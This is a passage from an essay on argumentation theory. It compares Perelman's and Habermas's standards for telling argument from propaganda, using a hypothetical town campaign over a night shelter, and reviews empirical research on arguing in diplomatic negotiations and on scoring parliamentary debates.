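Many critics have doubted whether an audience that exists only in the speaker's imagination can serve as a standard. Ede (1981), in *Rhetoric versus Philosophy*, argued that the universal audience fails in the role Perelman gave it, and raised the ironic possibility that he never escaped the rationalism he attacked. One passage in Perelman's book supports her, since Descartes could have agreed with it. According to that passage, argument before the universal audience must present its reasons as self-evident and timeless, and the most effective rhetoric there consists only of logical proof.

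On the next page, however, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca warn that people who invoke universal agreement are often just generalising their own intuition. The two pages are consistent if the first reports what rationalist philosophers have claimed and the second explains what those philosophers were doing, but Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca do not say so explicitly.

John W. Ray, in *Perelman's universal audience* (1978), placed the universal audience in the tradition of Rousseau's general will and Kant's categorical imperative, and thought it open to many of the same criticisms. People have often complained that Kant's test is empty because a clever person can word almost any principle to pass it. Similarly, the canvasser can't apply the standard "every reasonable person would agree" until she has decided who is reasonable.

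Once a speaker has decided who belongs to the universal audience, critics can say that she has merely chosen people like herself. *Argumentation And Contemporary Concerns For Justice* (2010) traces this problem through the later literature. Theorists invoke the universal audience to settle a conflict between particular audiences, and then have to recognise that it is itself a particular audience. Expressions such as "model ordinary people" hide the choice without justifying it. The paper also warns that whoever judges a dispute in the name of such an audience can pass off the interests of the powerful as impartiality.

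The book gives some grounds for this worry. A speaker whose argument fails to convince everyone can always call those who resist it stupid or abnormal. The only check Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca mention at that point is that she will look ridiculous if she excludes too many people, or people who are too intelligent. This check doesn't protect the nineteen who slept outdoors, because a speaker in a town of thousands can exclude them without looking ridiculous.

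The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst raise a related objection in a handbook they wrote with others. According to notes from McMaster University, they find the book's standard of rationality relativistic even with the universal audience taken into account. Their own theory judges arguers by rules for critical discussion. CNRS's *Persuade, Convince*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, says that Perelman's norm is a ranking of audiences, while other theories take theirs from logic or a system of rules. If each speaker does the ranking, two speakers who rank differently have no common measure. The reply in the McMaster notes is that the critics should then produce a standard that isn't relative and still does justice to the variety of arguments people use. Logic can show that the canvasser has contradicted herself, but it can't determine how much weight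 her reasons deserve.

James Crosswhite, an American philosopher of rhetoric, has defended the universal audience. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) reports his view that appeals to universality seem to force a choice between an empty abstraction and the outlook of a particular group, and that Perelman avoided this choice by distinguishing agreement in fact from agreement by right. When the canvasser says that anyone would have reason to shelter people on freezing nights, she is claiming agreement by right, not predicting how the world would vote. Her claim still has content, because anyone may object that he has no such reason, and she then owes him an answer.

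The same paper describes an open letter of April 1999 to Jack Straw, then Britain's Home Secretary. The Law Lords had decided that General Pinochet, Chile's former ruler, was immune for crimes committed before 1988, when British courts gained the power to try torture committed anywhere. The writer, whom Pinochet's men had tortured before that date, conceded the point of law but asked whether the earlier victims were not human beings too. British law is presented as something every reasonable person would accept, and the writer appealed beyond it to the conscience of those same people by pointing to victims the rule had left out.

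This example supports Crosswhite's reading, since appealing to a universal audience let someone without power demand an answer in terms that the powerful had already accepted. According to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, a statement loses its standing as a fact if new people join the audience, the others recognise them as able to judge, and the newcomers reject it. The man with the dog could correct the canvasser's picture of reasonable people in the same way, but only if somebody recognises him as able to judge, and to that extent the relativism remains.

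The 2010 paper would close the gap by appealing to the common good and the dignity that all human beings share. This would ensure that the man with the dog is heard. But the appeal is a moral premise, much like the universal respect that Benhabib asked Habermas to adopt openly, and one can ask whose common good is meant as easily as whose universal audience.

### The speaker's address and the parties' relation

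In the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas accepted Perelman's idea of convincing a universal audience as one of three descriptions of argument. It describes the aim of argument seen as a process. Seen as a procedure, argument aims to end a dispute with an agreement that rests on reasons, and seen as a product, it aims to redeem a claim. Habermas put most of his own effort into the procedure.

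Gross and Dearin, who admire Perelman, concede that he wrote almost exclusively about the arguments people make and neglected the process of arguing, where they think Habermas went much further. They also think Habermas's theory is too abstract to help anyone analyse an actual speech. The night-shelter case supports this. We can find the premises that only a shopkeeper would accept from the speech and some knowledge of the town, but to find out whether the canvasser would answer an objection, we would have to raise one with the canvasser.

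Perelman's test therefore concerns the people for whom a speaker claims her reasons hold. We can apply it to a leaflet, or to a sermon by a preacher who died centuries ago. Habermas's test concerns the relation between the parties. His principles (D) and (U) also call, where possible, for a real discussion among the people a norm affects, whereas Perelman's speaker has to imagine them.

A speaker may do well on Habermas's test and badly on Perelman's, or the reverse. If the open canvasser tells the shopkeepers plainly that she is giving them a shopkeeper's reason, and answers their questions, she is not deceiving them by Habermas's standard, but Perelman would say that she has only persuaded them. The hired canvasser's sentence about the nineteen sleepers gives a reason addressed to anyone, which is as wide an audience as Perelman could require, but he does badly on Habermas's test because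 of how he relates to the resident.

Perelman's theory gives some grounds for criticizing the hired canvasser. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca allowed a speaker to use reasons that don't move him, because different audiences need different arguments. But he is open to reproach if he does this with an audience he belongs to, and everybody belongs to the universal audience. The canvasser presents the nineteen sleepers as a reason for anyone, and hence for himself, but he is moved by his fee. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca didn't make this a firm rule, since an honest speaker's conviction may rest on an intuition that he can't put into words.

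They also described a man who has promised to support a candidate and then discusses the appointment with the selection committee. He is pleading a case and no longer looking for the best person. But they doubted that we can usually tell such pleading from an honest search for the best answer. We judge by the intentions we ascribe to people, rightly or wrongly, and those intentions can change during a conversation. Someone who argues for one side also often sincerely believes it is right. They thought the line was clear only where an institution or a known commitment fixes the speaker's role, as a court does for a lawyer. The resident has no such guide to the man at her door, who has not told her about his fee.

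## Do the two standards sort argument from propaganda correctly?

We can check whether a test sorts cases correctly only if we can judge the cases without it. The working sense of propaganda gives Habermas an advantage, because it already depends on whether the makers care if their claims would survive a challenge. Two other accounts of propaganda provide a harder check. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described propaganda that contains only facts, and the American philosopher Jason Stanley argued in *How Propaganda Works* (2015) that a speaker can produce propaganda while believing every word of it.

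Habermas judges persuasion by whether the speaker won agreement through reasons the hearer could challenge, and whether he had to hide any of his aims to do it. Perelman judges it by whether the speaker's reasons could hold for every reasonable person or only for the people in front of him. A speaker may persuade a particular audience, but he is at fault if he presents reasons that hold only for that audience as good for everyone.

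The table applies both standards to seven cases from the town's campaign. Its last column gives a plausible everyday verdict that relies on neither standard.

| Case | By Habermas's standard | By Perelman's standard | Is it propaganda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fanatic who welcomes questions but can't be moved | Fails, because no objection could make him withdraw | Convincing by his own picture of reasonable people | Not clearly |
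| Campaign made only of true statements | Fails if it works by hiding how the campaigners chose them | Fails if a better-informed audience would reject the argument | Often |
| Benevolent official who hides her aim | Fails as manipulation | Fails, because only people who share a mistake would agree | Yes, in a good cause |
| Hired advocate in court | Openly strategic, within a procedure that reasons decide | Persuades a particular audience and claims no more | No |
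| Openly declared threat | Openly strategic | Not argument | No, it is coercion |
| Canvasser with mixed motives | Passes while she answers objections honestly | Passes if her reasons hold for anyone | No |
| Fair rules, unequal time and money | Each speech passes, but the debate falls short | Passes | No, though the result may be as lopsided |

### Sincere speakers

Suppose a retired teacher believes that the shelter is part of a secret plan to drive families out and sell the street to developers. He holds open evenings about it and patiently answers every question. When someone shows him the council's accounts, he replies that conspirators would naturally forge them.

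The teacher hides no aim, so on the motive reading he acts communicatively. But a speaker who offers reasons also commits to withdrawing any claim he can't defend, and the teacher would never withdraw his. He doesn't know this about himself, which puts him close to what Habermas called systematically distorted communication. On the coordination reading, his listeners' agreement may still rest on reasons. A woman who studies his documents and decides that he is right has judged for herself, as she would if she read a book by a dead author, who can't withdraw a claim either.

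Perelman's distinction is less useful here. The teacher claims that every reasonable person would agree with him and regards anyone who disagrees as a dupe. Critics complain that speakers fill the universal audience with people like themselves, and he is a clear example.

The teacher may be more a product of someone else's propaganda than a propagandist himself. In *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, which Kuhns compiled, McLuhan credits Ellul with the remark that propaganda ends when dialogue begins. The teacher's listeners can question him, so his evenings are a dialogue for them, but hardly for him. According to *Effects on the Individual and Democracy*, a chapter on Ellul's work, Ellul thought propaganda hardens opinions and makes them resistant to new facts.

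A sincere speaker can still be a propagandist, however. In *Propaganda Defined*, the second chapter of his book, Stanley (2015) takes an example from Victor Klemperer, who recorded the language of Nazi Germany while living there. A young man who had lodged with Klemperer assured him that Hitler's party attacked the Jews only "for propaganda purposes" and that Hitler would be too busy to insult them once he was in power. The young man assumed that propagandists don't mean what they say. Klemperer thought that Hitler did mean it, and that he also used it with calculation to keep his followers loyal. Anyone who identifies propaganda by a speaker's secret disbelief will repeat the young man's mistake. Habermas's standard avoids it only if we give more weight to how a speaker treats objections, which the Nazis answered with prison, than to whether he believes what he says.

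A speaker who calculates isn't always a propagandist either. Suppose a canvasser believes in the shelter and also hopes that the campaign will win her a council seat in the spring. Habermas's 1981 definition would make her a strategic speaker, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers his 1986 wording, which lets a speaker pursue further goals through an agreement already reached, as long as she seeks that agreement "without reservation". Her ambition is harmless if voters come to trust her because she argued well. She acts strategically if a resident asks about the hostel across the river and she answers vaguely because an honest answer would lose her votes in the spring. Perelman's test ignores her ambition, since her reasons for the shelter hold equally for people who would never elect her. Under his test, she is at fault only if the vague answer leads someone to accept a bad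 argument.

### Nothing but facts

The group opposing the shelter prints a leaflet that says, "Police visited the street beside Northgate's night shelter 140 times last year." The number is correct. The group knows, but doesn't print, that police visited the street 210 times in the year before the shelter opened.

*Information and Propaganda* notes that propagandists realised long ago that lies don't serve their purposes and that "truth pays". Cunningham adds that they prefer truth only because it is strategically useful, since they want most of all to be believed. According to the introduction to an English edition of Ellul's book, even Goebbels insisted that the German army's communiqués be as accurate as possible.

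The leaflet fails both standards. The group succeeds only by hiding how it chose the number, and a reasonable person who learned the earlier figure would no longer count the 140 visits against shelters. Perelman's test is easier to apply here, since nobody can question a leaflet, but anyone can add the missing fact and see whether the argument still holds.

Some true statements mislead by what they insinuate. Stanley imagines an American politician who isn't a Muslim saying, "There are Muslims among us." The sentence is true, but the politician says it to sow fear. If someone objects that Muslims are no danger, the politician can reply that he never claimed they were. He has suggested a danger without openly making a claim that listeners could accept or reject, so he fails Habermas's test. He also fails Perelman's, because his sentence works as a warning only for people who already suspect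 Muslims.

Ellul's example of factual propaganda is harder, because it leaves out no obvious fact. Vridar's *News, Information and Propaganda (How the Three Become One)* (2018), a blog post, quotes his passage on Soviet propaganda after 1950, which drew on the country's undeniable scientific and economic progress. Ellul still called it propaganda, because the Soviet state used the facts to demonstrate its system's superiority and demand everybody's support. With Perelman's test, we could ask only whether economic growth is a reason for everyone to support a government. Under Habermas's test, the main fault lies outside the text, because Soviet citizens couldn't safely publish a reply.

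If a sincere economist in a free country offered the same figures as a reason to support the Soviet system, she would be arguing by Habermas's standard. Ellul might still call it propaganda, but then the open canvasser, who also uses a fact to ask for support, would be a propagandist too. *Propaganda and Democracy* (2016) distinguishes a broad sense of the word, meaning any persuasion for political purposes, from Stanley's narrower one. In the broad sense, much propaganda is argument, so no standard should be expected to separate the two.

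Ellul's account of action is a more serious challenge, because both standards concern how people come to agree. In *Propaganda*, he held that modern propaganda aims more at right action, which he called "orthopraxy", than at right belief. It is meant to produce "proselytes and militants", and it can get people to act against their own convictions. Afterwards they need to justify what they have done, and the propaganda supplies a justification.

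Suppose a volunteer asks the resident to tie a blue ribbon to her gate to be neighbourly, and she agrees without thinking about the shelter. Some of her neighbours congratulate her, others stop speaking to her, and a month later she is defending the shelter with arguments from a leaflet. Perelman's distinction does not apply to the ribbon request, because nobody gave her an argument. Habermas's coordination reading does apply, because the volunteer drew her into the campaign by something other than a claim that she accepted. But she is now sincere, gives reasons and answers questions, so we cannot judge the case from what she says now and have to know how she came to hold her view.

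Ellul overstated how lasting the effect is. He wrote that someone who acts in obedience to propaganda can never go back. He relied mainly on observations of people under Nazi and Communist rule, and he admitted that psychologists would strenuously deny that propaganda could produce such reflexes. The woman with the ribbon could still change her mind, though she would have to admit to her neighbours that she had been wrong.

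Ellul also described a slow preparation, "pre-propaganda", which gives people the assumptions that make later messages seem logical, and he counted much of what we call education as part of it. Someone prepared this way can freely accept a speaker's reasons, and an observer of that one conversation would notice nothing wrong. Everyone absorbs assumptions in childhood, so it would be too strict to disqualify agreement because it rests on assumptions the hearer never examined. The test should be whether people can question those assumptions later without punishment, which Habermas's rules of argument cover. Perelman's speaker, who grew up with the same assumptions as her audience, may never think of questioning them.

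### Hidden aims and open roles

The town's housing director believes, correctly, that the shelter will save lives. She tells voters, "If we vote no, we lose a £200,000 grant." The government offers the grant only for the shelter, but she knows many residents think it also pays for clearing snow, and she doesn't correct them.

She is manipulating the voters in Habermas's sense, and her reason persuades only people who share the mistake, so what she does fails both standards despite her good purpose. Stanley discusses a similar American case in *Propaganda in Liberal Democracy*, the chapter after his definitions. In February 2012 Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, used the phrase "fiscal cliff" for tax rises and spending cuts that were due to take effect together and threatened the economic recovery. They would have reduced the government's deficit drastically, but in a poll 47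 per cent of the public thought they would increase it, and only 14 per cent understood that they would reduce it.

Stanley assumed that Bernanke foresaw this misunderstanding and relied on it to save jobs, though he admitted he was speculating. He thought the public's continued confusion then helped politicians use fear of the deficit in the debt-ceiling crisis of October 2013. There is little evidence for either claim. A poll can't show what Bernanke intended, and American politicians had used fear of deficits for decades, as Stanley says. But the risk he describes is real. If the housing director wins her vote, the residents will still misunderstand the grant when the council next debates clearing snow.

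Officials can appeal to people's feelings without manipulating them. Stanley argued that warnings on cigarette packets are acceptable, although they are meant to frighten, because citizens have tacitly permitted the health ministry to warn them in this way. Under Habermas's standard the explanation is simpler, because smokers know why the warning is there.

Neither standard settles whether the director should deceive the voters if an honest campaign would fail. Stanley reports that democratic theorists disagree about such cases. Pure proceduralists, such as John Rawls and Joshua Cohen, hold that only a fair procedure matters. David Estlund and Hélène Landemore value fair deliberation because it leads to better policies. They too have reason to oppose deception, but anyone who holds their view would have to count the lives the shelter saves.

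After the vote, some neighbours go to court to stop the shelter and hire a barrister, who would have argued for the other side for the same fee. Like the hired canvasser, she wants to win, and no objection will change her goal. But everyone in court knows this, an opponent answers her, and the judge must give reasons for the decision. She is openly strategic, yet the court can still decide the case on the reasons given. In Perelman's terms, she persuades a particular audience, because her case rests on planning law that binds only the courts of one country, and she doesn't claim that it holds more widely.

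The setting matters as much as the fee. Stanley imagines a town meeting about fracking at which an advocate wins over the majority by deceit and turns out to have been paid. The losers would feel tricked, and he thinks they would be right to deny that the decision binds them. Since she both deceived people and hid her pay, the example doesn't show whether the pay alone would have mattered. The court case suggests that a fee does little harm where everyone knows about it and someone else has the job of replying.

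Both standards exclude a landlord's open threat to raise a tenant's rent from argument, and neither classifies him as a propagandist. But sorting speech this way doesn't rank it from better to worse. The landlord deceives nobody and the hired canvasser deceives almost everyone he calls on, yet most tenants would rather get a visit from the canvasser.

### Ideals turned against themselves

Stanley divided political propaganda by its effect on the ideals it invokes. Supporting propaganda tends to bring an ideal closer by emotional or other non-rational means, as when a government displays the flag to strengthen patriotism. Undermining propaganda appears to embody an ideal but tends to erode it. Stanley (2016), *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, gives the example of Southerners who appealed to freedom in the American Civil War while defending slavery. He thought a flawed ideology, in this case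 racism, kept people from noticing the contradiction.

Propagandists can use the ideal of fair argument, which poses a difficult test for Habermas and Perelman. Stanley quotes a guide that the American consultant Frank Luntz wrote in 2009 for The Israel Project, an organisation that promoted Israel's image abroad. The guide's first rule told speakers to "Show Empathy for both sides!" Stanley interprets this as advice to feign reasonableness.

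Suppose the shelter's opponents keep calling for another public hearing, so that everyone can speak, until the grant expires. Each request seems proper because the rules of argument let anyone question anything. If the opponents only want delay, they can't admit it, and their requests fail Habermas's standard. If they sincerely want more discussion, their requests meet it, although the town still loses its chance to decide. Stanley's definition depends on what a contribution tends to do, so the sincere opponents may be producing propaganda too.

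To apply Stanley's definition, we have to know what the ideal requires. The two sides in the town will disagree about whether a sixth hearing would improve the discussion or prevent the decision it was meant to produce. Stanley accepted that charges of propaganda will always be political and that it is often unclear at the time whether a contribution is propaganda. New Rambler Review's *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda* interprets his division between good and bad propaganda as depending on which political ideals are worthy. *Propaganda about Propaganda* grants that he showed propaganda need not be false, but calls his theory both too broad and too narrow. His test covers the sincere opponents, whom Habermas's does not, but to use it people must first agree on the kind of question that a procedural standard was supposed to leave open.

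Stanley also defended some propaganda as necessary. If most citizens don't regard a group as people whose views count, its members can't win a hearing by argument. In 1965 Martin Luther King organised the march from Selma to Montgomery and insisted on nonviolence, knowing that television viewers would see the marchers meet extreme violence. Habermas's 1981 definition would classify the march as strategic action, but his later scheme wouldn't count it as manipulation. King staged the confrontation, but the violence was real, and a viewer who learned of his plan had no reason to change her response. In Perelman's terms, the marchers were making white Americans include them among the people whose agreement counts.

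### An unequal debate

Now suppose everyone who comes to the town's meetings about the shelter may speak for three minutes, and nobody lies or threatens anyone. The opponents have £30,000 for leaflets and a committee of retired people with free afternoons. The supporters work shifts and share a photocopier. By polling day, most voters have read the case against the shelter a dozen times and the case for it once.

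Each leaflet may meet both standards. The imbalance doesn't affect the result of Perelman's test, because an argument is equally good whoever pays for the printing. Habermas's rules forbid using pressure to keep others from speaking, but a late warehouse shift isn't pressure in that sense. The debate violates only the broader assumption that conditions are close enough to the ideal for reasons to decide the outcome.

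Habermas knew about the problem from his own history of public debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in eighteenth-century coffee houses treated status differences as private matters and set them aside in argument. Once the reading public included people without property, inequality became one of the things they argued about, and interest groups with skilled public relations could manipulate opinion. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose criticism Plot summarises, thought that claiming to disregard status itself excludes people, because it keeps disadvantaged groups from having their disadvantages taken into account. The town's three-minute rule, for example, makes no allowance for people who had to miss the meeting.

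Stanley tried to explain what is wrong with such inequality "without premises about morality or justice". He argued that inequality damages people's knowledge, because those at the top come to believe they deserve their position and keep believing it despite clear evidence against it. In the town, the retired committee might sincerely think anyone who cared about the shelter would have found time to come. If Stanley is right about the psychology, an unequal society is worse at deliberating even when nobody cheats. But this gives a reason for more equality only to people who want good deliberation, or the democracy that depends on it.

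### The dilemma

Even if we could correct every doubtful verdict under a standard, a speaker could still ask why he should care whether his speech counts as argument or propaganda.

If we read the standard as a description, it only separates speakers who win agreement through reasons open to challenge from speakers who win it in other ways. An emotivist can draw this distinction as well as anyone. So can the hired canvasser's employer, who has to know how open argument works to choose which facts to hide. But knowing the distinction doesn't make either kind of persuasion better.

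Alternatively, we can read the standard as a norm that speakers *ought* to seek agreement through reasons open to challenge. On this reading, the hired canvasser does wrong because he treats the resident's judgement as an obstacle, though she has as much right to judge the matter as he has. But that explanation relies on equality and respect, which seem to be moral commitments, and a procedural standard was supposed to work without our settling those first.

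The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma in Habermas's theory of society. He held that modern societies suffer when money and administrative power take over relations that depend on people reaching agreement. He needs a moral premise to judge this bad, and without one he is only describing it. The philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach was among the first to object that explaining how communication holds a society together doesn't justify preferring it.

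Stanley noted that a follower of Kant would condemn all propaganda for bypassing people's rational will, but he chose not to depend on Kant's morality. He appealed to democracy instead, arguing that a law can bind free people without taking away their freedom only if they reached it by fair deliberation. This only postpones the problem, because the munition maker may not mind taking away other people's freedom.

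### Endorsing the norm as an attitude

An emotivist can accept the normative reading and say that the norm expresses her attitude. She opposes getting people's agreement by hidden means, and she urges others to oppose it too. Stevenson left room for this position, since he held that any preference for one method of persuasion over another is a normative matter.

This answers more of the critics' original complaint than they might expect. They wanted a standard that people could apply to speakers on their own side, and an attitude can be about how someone campaigns as well as about the goal. The emotivist may want the shelter badly and still be angry with the hired canvasser for the way he campaigns for it. She also doesn't have to say that her norm stops applying when people stop caring about it. She can consistently say now that manipulating her neighbours would be wrong even if a drug made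 her enjoy it.

She must spread the attitude by means that it permits, or she will be doing what the hired canvasser does. She can describe what happens to people who find out that a friendly stranger was paid, and ask her listeners to imagine being one of them. Some will come to share her attitude. Others will listen and remain indifferent, and she can say nothing more that they are bound to accept.

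The critics still object that this puts her attitude on the same footing as the munition maker's. She can reply that this is true only for someone who has no view about manipulation, and she has one. The reply is fair, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether her view is correct, because she will answer by expressing it again. So she has a standard she can use, but no support for it outside what people care about.

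### The realist's reply

A realist can say that people have an equal claim to judge matters for themselves, whether or not anyone believes it. On this view, the hired canvasser does wrong, and an employer who disagrees is mistaken. The dilemma then disappears, because the normative reading also describes a fact.

This defeats less of the purpose of a procedural standard than it seems to, because the realist needs only one kind of moral fact, about how speakers should treat hearers. She can leave open whether there are facts about what the town owes to people without beds, and a resident who disagrees with her about the shelter can still accept her judgement of the canvassers. Lafont's realism, which concerns the interests people have in common, covers much more.

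The realist's reply to the employer is no more effective than the emotivist's. If the employer denies that there is any such fact, the realist must give him reasons, perhaps the same ones the emotivist gave. The fact by itself doesn't settle the housing director's case either. If there are facts about respect, there are presumably also facts about the value of saving lives, and some realists would say that saving lives outweighs respect on a freezing night. Stanley points out that Kant rejected lying even for a noble purpose. A realist who agrees with Kant needs to know both that respect is owed and how much it weighs.

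Her reply succeeds for people who already believe in moral facts. Someone who doubts them will find this one no easier to accept than the others, so she can't offer it as common ground.

### Habermas's own reply

Habermas rejected the choice between the two readings. He thought the norm comes from the practice of speaking, so people who talk to each other have already accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak kind of necessity. Societies like ours have no substitute for language for coordinating what people do, so their members can't opt out of making claims and answering for them. An observer can describe the expectation that speakers will answer for what they say, but participants in a conversation have to rely on it.

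This describes the resident's position well, because the hired canvasser got her vote by acting as though he accepted her standard. The reply also explains why Habermas refused to work out society's basic norms in advance and then check societies against them, as he accused Rawls of doing. He left the criticism to the people who had been misled.

But the resident's complaint counts against the canvasser only if people should keep the commitments that others rely on. Most speakers accept this without argument, and Habermas can say that they have no practical alternative, but he can't say this about each occasion. The hired canvasser can deceive the residents of one street while the rest of the town stays honest, so the need for communication only gives him a reason to want other people to be sincere.

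The reply is weakest in the employer's case. He chose the sentence, tested it and paid to have it delivered, but he has never spoken to the resident, so he has made no claim to her and broken no commitment. If his canvasser believes in the shelter and knows nothing about the testing, no one at the door is insincere. To blame the employer, we have to say that he shouldn't treat the town's voters as a number to be increased, even though he never promised them anything.

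## Can an observer tell which kind of speech is taking place?

The resident may agree that speakers ought to seek agreement through reasons she can challenge, and still not know whether the man at her door is doing so. She hears one sentence and has a minute to judge it. Researchers with transcripts, interviews and several years should be better able to tell, and a group of German political scientists has tried. They studied international negotiations, where communicative action seems unlikely because diplomats are instructed to advance their own country's interests.

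### Argument among diplomats

*Let's Argue!* (Risse, 2000) distinguished three ways people deal with one another. They may pursue fixed interests, follow the rules of their role, or argue to find out what is true or right. Risse drew these as the corners of a triangle and expected most real dealings to fall somewhere inside it. He placed "rhetorical action" between pursuing interests and arguing to find the truth. In rhetorical action, a speaker gives reasons to win others over but isn't open to theirs. The retired teacher with his conspiracy theory is an example, as is a well-briefed hired canvasser.

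Risse suggested signs that would help an observer tell which kind of speech is taking place. Speakers who argue don't cite their rank as a reason, and they say the same thing to different audiences. When someone accuses them of breaking a norm, they justify themselves instead of dismissing the charge. Weak parties sometimes prevail over strong ones, and some speakers change their minds when we would not expect it from their interests.

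His main example is the negotiation of 1989 and 1990 over German unification. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, didn't want a united Germany in NATO. In February 1990 the American Secretary of State, James Baker, asked him whether he would prefer an independent Germany with no American troops, and Gorbachev promised only to think about it. At a summit at the end of May, President George Bush argued that Germany had a right to choose its own alliance under principles that Gorbachev also accepted. Gorbachev agreed during the meeting, which startled his advisers so much that some of them began quarrelling in front of the Americans.

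Several of Risse's signs are present, but the case isn't conclusive. The Soviet economy was failing and Moscow needed Western credit, so the principle may have given Gorbachev a dignified way to accept what he could no longer prevent. Risse replied that Moscow could have left its 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, or forced the Germans to choose between unity and NATO in an election year. This shows that Gorbachev had a choice, but not why he made it. The participants don't even agree about who gave way. Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked for Bush, describe a concession by Gorbachev, but Gorbachev writes in his memoirs that Bush accepted that Germany could leave NATO. Risse suspected Gorbachev of quoting selectively from the Soviet record.

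Risse found little evidence that the Americans were open to persuasion themselves. On the motive reading, only one side acted communicatively. On the coordination reading, the agreement still counts as communicative action if Bush's principle persuaded Gorbachev.

Risse's other case is governments accused of abusing their own citizens, which usually begin by rejecting the norm and ridiculing their accusers. Under pressure they accept the norm in words, and their critics can then ask why they keep breaking it. Indonesian forces committed a massacre in East Timor in November 1991. The following year, Indonesia's delegate told the United Nations Human Rights Commission that his country strictly prohibited torture, and by 1996 the government was giving the commission a detailed list of measures against abuses. Risse called this "argumentative self-entrapment", because governments that start by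 only making speeches end up in a real exchange of reasons.

Such a government's motives may have changed over time, or it may have found that giving detailed answers was the easiest way to protect its foreign aid. Its delegate would say much the same in either case.

### What transcripts leave out

In *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) reported on a larger project covering talks on child labour, landmines, the International Criminal Court, nuclear weapons, trade and climate change. They had first assumed that people who argue must want to find the truth, and had hoped to distinguish arguing from bargaining in the successive phases of a negotiation.

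The researchers had to change both the assumption and the plan because delegates argued constantly, usually while bargaining. A delegate who demands a concession for his country will support the demand with a treaty or a scientific finding, so counting the arguments and threats in a transcript reveals very little. The researchers also could not infer from delegates' words whether they were seeking agreement or advantage.

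Diplomatic secrecy only partly explains why observers have trouble telling the two kinds of speech apart. A competent delegate who cares only about his country's advantage acts as a sincere delegate would. He still has to listen, respond to objections and seem open to a better argument, because colleagues soon ignore a man who repeats himself.

The records were also poor. Written minutes existed for only four of the cases, and the researchers could observe the talks in two. Much of the conversation took place in corridors, and many interviewees had trouble remembering who had argued what. The researchers dropped a study of the European Union's emission limits for lack of data, and ran out of funding before they could finish some of the others as planned. The plan to infer motives from speeches did not work out. *Theoretical Paradise – Empirically Lost?*, an article from the project by Nicole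 Deitelhoff, who studied the criminal court, and Harald Müller, reflects this in its title.

### The conditions of talk

The project instead studied the conditions under which arguments change minds. In pure bargaining, each side only needs to assess the other's offers and threats. In an argument, speakers appeal to something outside themselves that both sides accept, such as an earlier treaty, evidence, or an audience whose consent they need. An observer can see these appeals without knowing what anyone privately wants.

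The researchers compared what each delegation said before, during and after the talks to find out whether arguments had made a difference. They looked for results that the balance of power couldn't explain and for delegates who openly conceded a point. They also compared the reasons delegations gave for the final result, inferring a reasoned consensus if the reasons were the same and a compromise if they differed. This follows Habermas's view that people agree in the strict sense only when they accept a claim for the same reasons. However, delegations may also give the same reasons because a shared explanation suits them all.

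Governments had long regarded child labour as a product of poverty, and this view had blocked progress for years. In talks on the issue, officials of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, presented evidence that child labour also prolongs poverty, which gave poor countries a reason to act before they became rich. Similarly, armies had defended landmines as militarily useful until the Red Cross produced a study finding that the damage they did to the surrounding societies far outweighed their modest usefulness.

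The labour officials also knew their audience. They framed child labour as a problem of development because presenting it purely as a violation of individual human rights would not have worked in an organisation that deals mainly with social rights. This looks a little like the employer's choice of sentence, but the delegates could check the evidence about poverty, and they would have had no reason to reject it after learning why the officials had framed the issue that way.

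*Deliberately Changing the Discourse* (Risse and Ulbert, 2005) groups the conditions by setting, speaker and how the speaker frames an argument to fit listeners' existing beliefs. An established body of rules helped. For example, a diplomat from a nuclear power lost his case at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty when he seemed to question the treaty's duty to disarm. Speakers did better if others thought them knowledgeable and impartial. The American delegation at the criminal court talks lost trust by behaving inconsistently.

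None of the eight hypotheses turned out to be a firm rule. Ulbert and colleagues found that being unsure of one's own interests was neither necessary nor sufficient for being persuaded, although the researchers had expected it to make people easier to persuade. Publicity could help or hinder argument. Behind closed doors, delegates could think aloud without defending their instructions. In public they had to justify themselves, which favoured argument as long as they didn't know what the audience already wanted. If they did know, they tended to play to their supporters.

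These findings would help someone design the town's meetings, but they concern only when arguments are effective. A trusted speaker in a well-ordered forum is also best placed to mislead people. The housing director had every advantage on the list when she let voters misunderstand the grant.

### Scoring a debate

The Discourse Quality Index leaves out speakers' motives. Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues presented it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) to score parliamentary debates by standards drawn from Habermas. A coder reads the record speech by speech, picks out the passages in which a speaker demands a decision, and scores them under the headings in this table.

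| Heading | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Others interrupt the speaker | The speaker can speak freely |
| Level of justification | A demand without any reason | More than one reason, each clearly linked to the demand |
| Content of justification | An appeal to one group's interests | An appeal to the common good or to the needs of the worst off |
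| Respect for groups | Only disparaging remarks about the people a policy would help | An expressly favourable remark about them |
| Respect for others' demands | Contempt for what opponents ask | Express respect for it |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignoring them | Acknowledging their value |
| Constructive politics | Holding to one's own position | Proposing a compromise |

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a debate in the British House of Commons. They reported that different coders scored the same speeches in much the same way, and they credited this reliability to their detailed instructions and their focus on observable behaviour.

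Simple percentages can exaggerate this agreement, especially when a feature is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 speeches and each finds 10 that acknowledge the value of a counterargument, but only 5 speeches are on both lists. The coders agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither picked, or 90 per cent of the speeches. But if each had picked 10 speeches at random, they would have agreed on about 82 per cent. Researchers therefore often use a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

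Even perfect agreement among coders would not show why anyone spoke. Steenbergen and colleagues excluded sincerity because a coder could only guess whether a politician's stated preference was the real one. Their index therefore omits one of Habermas's three validity claims, the one on which the two canvassers differ. The index doesn't measure factual accuracy either, so the leaflet about 140 police visits could earn points for linking its reason well to its conclusion.

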